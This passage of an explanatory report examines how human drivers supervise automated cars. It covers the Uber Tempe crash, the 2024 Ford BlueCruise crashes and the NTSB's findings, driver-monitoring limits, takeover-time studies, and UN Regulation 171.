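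Uber's cameras could have replaced some of that supervision, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for good performance in the last quarter of 2017.

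### What the video showed

The inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez taking a phone from her backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the centre console. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards that spot. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph covers a third of a mile. It passed without incident on the same stretch of Mill Avenue about 23 minutes before the crash, and she continued to look down afterwards.

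Vasquez looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the impact. The last look began about six seconds before the car hit Herzberg and lasted about five. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet, but its data show that she had not touched it. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

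### Whether Vasquez could have prevented the crash

Vasquez could have seen Herzberg. Nothing blocked her view during the last 5.6 seconds, and investigators who visited the site at night found it much brighter than it looks in the dashcam footage. But even if she had been watching, she could not have seen how the software was classifying Herzberg. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, so an operator had to judge from the car's behaviour whether it would respond.

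She also had the means to stop the car. Braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob would have immediately disengaged the system. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake.

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who began braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of Herzberg. A driver who noticed her when the sensors detected her would have had 3.5 seconds to begin braking. The NTSB rounded this to a range of two to four seconds and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But a person supervising a self-driving car may spend some of that time waiting to see whether it will brake by itself, and Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. Two seconds leaves little time for that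 hesitation, though four should be enough.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. Nineteen minutes earlier, the system had warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. An alert when the sensors first detected Herzberg might therefore have been early enough even for a distracted operator. The software gave none then because it had not yet predicted a collision.

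The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But she had put her phone in position before setting off, unlike the volunteers in Mackworth's vigilance studies, who lost concentration while trying to keep it. Complacency may still explain why she thought the risk was small, since she had completed that route 73 times in self-driving mode.

### The prosecution and the safety investigation

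In 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's Office cleared Uber of criminal charges. The company had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to the Phoenix television station 12News. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) imposed three years of supervised probation and ordered her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. It did not decide whether the offence would eventually count as a felony or a misdemeanour.

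County attorney Rachel Mitchell said Vasquez had been responsible for operating a vehicle that killed a woman. Albert Morrison, one of Vasquez's lawyers, did not deny that his client bore some responsibility, but said Uber, the state government and Herzberg did too. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. It classifies the car as Level 3, but Vasquez's job did not allow her to look away, and watching the road would have given her more than an instant to respond.

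The NTSB also put Vasquez first, finding that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing failings at Uber, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: poor assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager with no experience in safety management. Its instructors used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block.

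Vice chairman Bruce Landsberg argued in a separate statement that Uber's managers had also become complacent. They had removed the second operator because everything was going well, and Vasquez had stopped watching for the same reason.

The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight. She was crossing at night, and blood tests found a level of methamphetamine likely to have impaired her judgement. Arizona had just begun to require companies testing empty cars to state in writing that they met a few basic conditions. Uber did not have to do this because its cars had an operator inside.

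*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish, then a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, uses "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation. Elish had posted a version of the paper in 2016, before the crash, so she did not devise the idea to fit Vasquez.

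One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them drew attention away from the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what the operators could know and do.

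Vasquez only partly fits the concept. The operators at Three Mile Island were looking at their instruments and got the wrong information, whereas she would probably have seen Herzberg if she had looked up. Her conviction did not blame someone who was powerless. The concept describes Uber's position better, because the company had removed the other safeguards and still faced no criminal charge. Uber did, however, pay a settlement, lose permission to test in Arizona and receive detailed public criticism from the NTSB.

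### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also created a separate safety department.

After the crash, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system drove. Engineers had fixed the radar problem by changing the frequency of Uber's units, and had worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority. Uber's software no longer withheld braking in an emergency and could brake to make a crash less severe. Uber quadrupled the maximum rate at which braking could increase, and reported no increase in false alarms at its new, lower speeds. The software also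 kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The result shows that Uber's engineers fixed a failure they already knew about, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle other hazards. The original and revised software both date from 2018 and are no guide to the driverless fleets now on the road. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in 2020.

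## Ford's hands-free system and two fatal crashes in 2024

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to keep drivers from using partial automation on unsuitable roads and to find a better way to check drivers' attention than detecting a hand on the wheel. Ford was not among the six because it did not yet sell a Level 2 system. Its later system, BlueCruise, launched with both safeguards. The hands-free mode works only on approved highways that have entry and exit ramps and have been mapped in detail, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head.

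In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, about a week apart, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. The NTSB investigated the crashes together and found no pre-existing mechanical defect in either Ford.

Like Autopilot, BlueCruise combines automatic steering with adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver sets and slows down for slower traffic. The hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph.

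### San Antonio

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 70 mph. A Mach-E hit it from behind at 74.7 mph. The Honda overturned, and its 56-year-old driver died. Investigators could not establish why he had stopped, but his blood alcohol level, about four times the Texas legal limit, may explain it.

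The road was straight, lit and nearly empty. The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds at his speed. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on, although neither he nor a witness remembered seeing them. The witness had come upon the Honda 5 to 15 seconds earlier, by her varying estimates, and had changed lanes in time to avoid it.

The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, had minor injuries and showed no signs of intoxication. He had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

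### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia where the speed limit was 45 mph instead of the usual 55. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died. One had been standing beside the Elantra, and the other was getting out of it.

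The Ford's driver was 23 and had been drinking. The NTSB used a hospital test taken three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol at the time of impact was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, but the test could not show how recently. Two seconds before the impact, the car's camera photographed her facing forward with her eyes open and a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, in her left hand. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators never got to examine the phone.

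She had less time to react than the driver in San Antonio. The shape of the road limited her view of the Elantra to about 524 feet, or 5 seconds at her speed. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have blocked some of that view before it swerved around the stopped cars. At 45 mph she would have had nearly 8 seconds, which the NTSB considered enough for an attentive driver to begin avoiding the Elantra. The hazard was still difficult, and the driver of the Genesis lost control and hit the barriers after getting past the stopped cars.

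### Why neither car slowed down

Adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking can each slow a Mach-E for traffic ahead. They work separately, and both failed to respond in these crashes.

Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. It treats a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so it can still respond to a car that brakes to a halt within their range. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph rule. Drivers were also unlikely to discover the rule from experience. They would have seen the car slow behind moving traffic at 75 mph, and perhaps stop for stationary cars at lower speeds, and could reasonably have assumed that it would also stop for stationary cars at 75 mph.

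Ford told the NTSB that it had chosen this restriction because of false alarms. A fast car has to identify obstacles at long range, where its sensors are more likely to mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle. The car might then brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind, the same risk that had led Uber to delay its emergency braking by a second.

Designers of automatic braking have to balance false stops against missed obstacles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes 10,000 signs and bridges at highway speed for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and that its sensors mistake one in 1,000 of those signs and bridges for a vehicle. The car will brake unnecessarily ten times for every real obstacle it meets. Requiring stronger evidence before braking might cut the ten false stops to one, but the car would then miss some real obstacles. Ten false stops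 could still be worth accepting if they rarely caused collisions, because missing a stopped vehicle is dangerous. The NTSB cites a study that puts the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at 74 mph at about 76%.

The right balance also depends on whether the driver is watching the road. Attentive drivers will deal with most of the stopped vehicles that the car ignores, so a designer can let it ignore more of them. But the 65 mph rule still applied when BlueCruise was steering and the driver's hands were off the wheel. Between 65 and 80 mph, the cruise control left the driver to respond to every stationary vehicle, with little else to do, and Bainbridge had pointed out that people struggle to stay alert in that role.

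Emergency braking had no such cut-off. The manual said it could detect vehicles up to the car's top speed, but warned that it performed less well at night. The system braked only if the camera and radar together gave it high confidence that the hazard was real. Ford said it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. The Mach-E had done well in independent tests of emergency braking, but in those tests the car approached stationary targets at no more than 50 mph.

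The Philadelphia car recorded what its sensors detected in the last two seconds before the impact. They tracked the Genesis as it moved out of the lane, then detected no vehicle until 0.4 seconds before the impact, when they picked up a stationary one 49 feet ahead. That detection had a confidence rating of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The car requested a collision warning during the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help, and kept no record of whether the warning sounded.

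Drivers could also switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise hands-free, the mode in which they are most likely to need that backup. The braking came back on the next time they started the car. Neither driver in the two crashes had switched it off, so this option did not contribute to them.

In May 2024, NHTSA issued a federal standard that requires better emergency braking in most new cars by September 2029. The cars will have to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness, and at least begin braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began to brake hard 146 feet from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph, reducing the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. The standard does not require that much braking above 62 mph, so the benefit in a crash like San Antonio's is uncertain.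 In Philadelphia, the standard would have required a car keeping to the 45 mph limit to stop before hitting the Elantra.

### Cruising at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone

The Mach-E had a function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that could have slowed it down for the work zone. It reads speed-limit signs with the front camera, compares them with the map and adjusts the cruising speed. BlueCruise did not require drivers to use this function, and those who did could set it to cruise at up to 20 mph above the limit.

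The car does not record whether this function is on. The NTSB inferred that it was off in Philadelphia, because with the function on, a 45 mph limit and the full tolerance would have capped the cruising speed at 65 mph. This assumes the camera had read the temporary signs. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph with the full tolerance. But the signs were clear, and Ford gives the camera priority over the map when they disagree, so the NTSB is probably right.

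The work zone did not restrict the hands-free mode either. Closed or narrowed lanes typically disengage it, but these lanes were still wide enough for the mode to stay on. A lower speed limit has no effect unless the speed function is on.

Ford lets the driver choose the speed, as in an ordinary car. But a driver in an ordinary car mainly has to judge the road and her own reactions. In a Mach-E she also needed to know that above 65 mph the cruise control would not respond to a parked car, and that emergency braking became unreliable at highway speed in the dark. The NTSB did not think it reasonable to expect drivers to weigh limits like these. BlueCruise's other mode, which requires hands on the wheel, worked at up to 113 mph.

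### How a brief glance reset the alarm

Ford's camera measured attention more directly than the wheel sensors in Tesla's early cars. Its software treated the driver as distracted after 5 seconds of continuous looking away from the road. At 72 mph a car covers 32.2 metres a second, so in that time it travels:

32.2 × 5 = 161 metres

The car then displayed a message, usually with a chime. If the driver kept looking away, it added a continuous sound and an alert the driver could feel. Finally it braked to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

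Looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer. A driver could therefore watch a film for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this throughout a journey without hearing a chime. He would spend 96% of the journey looking away from the road, and at 72 mph he would travel about 155 metres between glances.

The driver in San Antonio was far from that extreme. The car recorded where he was looking in the last five seconds before the crash. The distances here are calculated from his speed.

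| Seconds before impact | Where the driver was looking | Distance covered (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 47 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 13 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 53 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 13 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 33 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, in three short glances. The software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

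Glances this short can be enough to spot a hazard, but mainly for people who expect one. In laboratory studies that the NTSB cites, viewers could recognise a road hazard from less than half a second of video when half of the clips contained one. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers who saw them briefly missed obvious hazards 57% of the time. A car stopped in the centre lane of a quiet highway at night must be even rarer than that.

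Ford had some reason not to make the alarm stricter. Careful drivers look at their mirrors and instruments all the time, and if the alarm went off at every glance, they would soon learn to ignore it. None of this driver's three looks at the screen exceeded the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines allow for a single glance at an in-car device, but he looked away too many times and watched the road too little in between. Counting the earlier alerts, the NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. European safety testers expect a warning after 10.

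A stricter alarm might not have saved the Honda's driver. The Ford had sounded two alerts, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and already in view. The Ford's driver had to look back at the road to clear the alert, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. The alert worked as Ford had designed it, but he still didn't see the Honda. Requiring a longer look before the timer reset, or suspending the hands-free mode after repeated alerts, would have improved the chances of avoiding the crash, but nobody can say whether either would have been enough.

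### A phone that counted as the road

In Philadelphia, the monitoring software classified the driver, with high confidence, as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds. Investigators ran a test at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, in November 2024 to find out how the software could have been wrong.

Investigators used a parked Mach-E of the same model year and a test driver who copied the position in the photograph, with his forearms against the steering wheel. On request, he looked at markers on the windscreen, at others just below it, and at a phone held at the top of the wheel, first upright and then sideways. The investigators noted how the software classified each look.

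The system classified looks at the phone in both positions as looks at the windscreen. With no phone in the way, it correctly classified a look at the top of the steering wheel as a look at the instruments. It also classified looks just below the windscreen as off the road, although one classification switched back and forth while the driver held the phone sideways. The camera points up at the driver's face from the steering column and cannot see what is between the top of the wheel and the windscreen, so the system can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze but cannot detect whether a phone is blocking the view.

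The test used only one man in a parked car, and he was three inches taller than the woman he was standing in for. It is enough to prove that the flaw exists, but not that she was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded only that the system "would have permitted" her to do so without an alert. She might have been staring through the windscreen, too drunk to take in what was there. Ford had not designed the camera to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

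### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was that the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and did not respond to the Honda. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the hands-free system. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position in the road, which may have been a result of its driver's drinking.

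The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was again the driver's failure to respond. The board attributed this to the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. It said the distraction stemmed from her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed also contributed, as did Ford's poor integration of its speed function with BlueCruise, which had let her drive that fast. The board criticised the driver monitoring at length in its findings but did not list it as a cause of either crash.

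The evidence of overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash. That driver was sober, had bought the car new and had driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He understood how BlueCruise worked, and he kept returning to the screen after two alerts. People also stare at navigation screens in ordinary cars, but they have to keep steering, which limits how long they can look down.

The NTSB could not interview the driver in the Philadelphia crash or establish how well she knew the system. It inferred overreliance partly from the way she held her phone, apparently to avoid alerts, but she may have just been resting her arms on the wheel. Drunk drivers also kill people without automation, and crashes involving alcohol accounted for 30% to 32% of American road deaths between 2020 and 2023. BlueCruise may have kept the Philadelphia driver in her lane when she would otherwise have drifted, but it also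 made it easier for her to hold a phone while drunk in a car traveling at 72 mph.

Partial automation might be worth these risks if it prevented many other crashes. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The study found that Nissans and BMWs with partial automation had no lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result is weak evidence about BlueCruise. But it suggests that emergency braking, which works just as well when a person is steering, may provide most of the safety.

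### Crashes the manufacturer did not know about

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an internet forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. NHTSA requires carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use, but they can report only the ones they know about. Ford's cars sent the company data on BlueCruise, but not on whether the airbags had deployed.

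Tesla's cars send far more crash data automatically. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,439 of the crashes in NHTSA's Level 2 database, or about 85%, while Ford submitted 35 reports. Some of that gap may be due to how the systems perform and how much people use them, but much of it is probably due to which companies find out about their crashes. Ranking manufacturers by these counts would therefore count against the one with the best reporting.

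The cars' own records were also incomplete. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the sensor data and road images saved nothing. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived. The Philadelphia module saved only two seconds of data from before the crash, which was too little to show when the Genesis had moved aside. Investigators needed Ford's help even to confirm that BlueCruise was on.

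### The recommendations of 2026

When the NTSB (2026) announced its findings on 31 March, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said, "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology." Two weeks later, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation and asked for replies within 90 days.

Two of the recommendations are for Ford. First, the board wants Ford's driver monitoring to add up short distractions over time, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. Second, it wants BlueCruise to run only when emergency braking is on, and the speed function to use tolerances that suit the road and what the system can handle. The second recommendation would take some choices away from drivers, but they could still brake or steer at any moment,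 which are the choices that matter most in an emergency.

The board asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. It also wants those cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record what the automation was doing. NHTSA had planned to consider wider recording requirements but dropped the idea in 2025.

The NTSB favours technology that can override drunk drivers. It repeated an earlier request that NHTSA require new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Congress had ordered a rule on such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline. Technology that stopped a drunk driver from moving the car would have kept the Ford off Interstate 95 that night, with or without BlueCruise.

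The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that would address known limitations of this kind, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. It did not ask Ford to change the 65 mph rule or explain it in the manual. A lower maximum speed would ease the trade-off between false braking and missed obstacles, because a slower car needs less distance to stop and its system has more time to gather evidence before braking. However, a car held to 65 mph on a 70 mph highway would be slower than much of the traffic, and its owner might prefer to drive manually.

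Both recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles. Tesla had changed the warnings in two million existing cars with a software update, and Ford could probably use one to require a longer glance before the timer resets.

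## Experiments on whether drivers can supervise and take over

Making Ford drivers look at the road for longer would help only if drivers who see a hazard also act on it. Researchers at Volvo Cars tested whether drivers do on a track near Gothenburg, Sweden. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports that 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit an obstacle while looking at it, even though the researchers had told every driver that they were responsible for supervising the car.

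### A rubbish bag in the road

The 106 volunteers in the experiments worked for Volvo, but not on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car for about 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h (43 mph), with no other traffic. The lead car then swerved around an object in the lane, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see the object from a crest about 11 seconds away, but the lead car then hid it until it was about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, ahead. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later worked out from the recordings when each driver reacted.

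In the first experiment, the car braked by itself. The researchers asked the 30 drivers to supervise it, but also told them it was designed to drive itself the whole way, and gave no reminders. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one of them looked away for almost 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake or warn the drivers, so they had to avoid the object themselves. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual about their role and the car's limits. The other 60 were told during half an hour of training that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. All 76 got a reminder if they looked away for 3.4 seconds, or looked away too much over a longer period. Half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the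 wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for 5 seconds.

| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Manual; reminders to look at the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training; reminders to look at the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Training; reminders to look at the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The reminders got drivers to look at the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers without them. Most drivers in the last group also held the wheel, including seven of the nine who crashed. Holding the wheel clearly wasn't enough to prevent those seven crashes, though groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

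### Waiting for the car to act

Pipkorn and colleagues compared drivers who said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle (high trust) with drivers who had not (low trust). Both groups showed surprise at about the same moment, typically seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. Low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 high-trust drivers. About a third of the 21 never touched the wheel and about half never steered, although almost everyone was watching the road throughout the last two seconds.

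One driver explained, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." The driver could see the road clearly but was wrong about what the car would do. The first condition of control is knowing the machine's state, which includes knowing whether it is about to respond. Waiting to find out also takes time. At 70 km/h, a driver who waits for two of the three available seconds has about 19 metres left in which to steer.

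The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the timings because drivers gave them after the event, and having just hit a rubbish bag without braking may well lead a driver to say that he trusted the car. High trust also does not fully explain the crashes, since 25 drivers who reported it avoided crashing.

A visible mistake by the car did not ensure that drivers would later intervene in time. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane with each of the 16 drivers who had read the manual, and six did not steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

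The 28% figure doesn't estimate how often people would crash on a real road. The volunteers knew they were in a study, a safety driver sat in the back seat, and hitting a bag or an inflatable car would do little harm. Some drivers who crashed gave this as a reason for not reacting. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people do. But the volunteers had only half an hour to grow complacent, while an owner may have had months.

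The experiments also had no comparison group driving by hand, so they can't show how many people would have hit the same object in an ordinary car. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* made a similar comparison in a simulator. Drivers started braking or steering later, and with less time left before a collision, when they were supervising a Level 2 car than when they were driving themselves. Most drivers anticipated the hazards when driving manually.

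A takeover request from the car can remove doubt about who should act. In related Swedish experiments, fewer drivers crashed when the car issued a request before reaching the same kind of obstacle. But a car can issue a useful request only if it detects the obstacle or detects that it is reaching its limits, and a Level 2 car may do neither.

### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request to take over, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button to resume control. The 520 average times for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

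Comparisons within the same experiments show what made drivers faster or slower.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
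| Hearing a request, compared with only seeing one | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The last comparison includes at most five studies. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even though older people generally react more slowly.

Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent, partly because they don't always respond as quickly as they can. When they have time to spare, they check their mirrors and settle into a driving position first, so a long takeover can be a sign of care. Putting down a phone also takes time, and in a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the request.

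The effect of practice suggests that ordinary owners would take over more slowly than the published averages indicate. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so volunteers often took over more than once and learned what to expect. A driver facing a first takeover request has had no such practice, and is in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operators.

### Why a quick response can be a bad one

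Drivers can put their hands on the wheel before they understand what is happening. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and distinguished the first touch of the controls from the first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%. The time drivers take to reach the controls varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely reflexive, so it is a poor measure of whether they are ready to drive.

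A driver may consciously take control and still make the wrong input. Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* combined 51 studies and found that faster takeovers were associated with harder braking and cornering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Taking over quickly did not necessarily cause these problems, because an emergency makes drivers react faster and also makes a crash more likely.

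The two meta-analyses reached conflicting results on how urgency affects takeover time. Sekadakis and Yannis associated urgent requests with takeover times about 37% longer, while Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations. The two teams may have measured different things, because Zhang and colleagues classified situations mainly by the time left before a collision.

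A driver can respond quickly to a warning and still be unable to prevent a fatal crash. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 in Anhui, China, was approaching motorway roadworks at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on. By Xiaomi's account, the driver steered and braked about a second after the car warned of an obstacle. The car hit a concrete barrier within the next three seconds, and all three people inside died.

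### Why an average makes a poor safety limit

If a car allows only the average takeover time, many drivers will need longer. Liang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which older drivers who were reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to resume control, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a log-normal curve gives a rough estimate of how many drivers would need more time than the car allows.

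| Time allowed | Drivers who would need longer |
|---|---|
| 4.3 seconds, the average | 42% |
| 7.8 seconds | 5% |
| 10.3 seconds | 1% |
| 14.0 seconds | 0.1% |

These percentages depend on the assumed curve, and the smallest ones are the least reliable. The real tail also includes drivers whom few experiments test, such as those who have fallen asleep. Some published averages leave out participants who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they were. Zhang and colleagues warn that their own averages can't show how much time is safe, because the slowest responses cause the crashes.

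Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go better when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse again when the warning comes unnecessarily early. A driver who sees no problem ahead may treat an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in each situation and add a buffer. This would help someone holding a phone, but the car would have to recognise unusually slow drivers in advance. They acknowledge that the idea needs more research.

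### Drivers on real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used real cars. Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The average time for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But manufacturers' test drivers supervise cars for a living and expect to intervene, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly ordinary owners would take over.

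*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with people who use Tesla's Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving. One driver sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and stopped steering. Another found it hard to get the car to detect that they were holding the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. NHTSA had found the same problem after the Autopilot recall.

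The interviews suggest that owners can come to treat nudging the wheel as a chore separate from watching the road, but they can't show how common these experiences are.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Experiments on failures can't settle whether partial automation makes driving safer overall. The best available evidence comes from comparisons of Nissan and BMW vehicles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which found no convincing benefit from adding partial automation. When IIHS published the results in July 2024, its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. By contrast, earlier IIHS research found that automatic emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by about half.

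The comparisons could have missed a real benefit, because they depended on whether a car had partial automation and not on whether the driver was using it. In an invented case, owners use the system for 20% of their driving, and it prevents a quarter of the crashes they would otherwise have had during that time. If crashes are spread evenly over all their driving, the total falls by only:

0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%

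Researchers would need about 6,000 crashes in each group of cars to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, whether it was an increase or a decrease.

The main contrary figures come from Tesla, but they compare different roads, cars and drivers. The independent evidence doesn't support selling partial automation as a safety feature, nor does it show that these systems increase crashes overall.

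### Rules for cars that need a supervisor

Victor and colleagues concluded that designers can either build a car that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and must take an active part. Rules for Level 2 cars are meant to do the second.

**UN Regulation 171** took effect in September 2024 and covers Level 2 systems in Europe, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the United States or China. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and it can let the driver look away from the road for no more than five seconds before telling them to look back. If the driver ignores a series of stronger warnings, the car must stop. Repeated inattention disables the system until the driver restarts the car.

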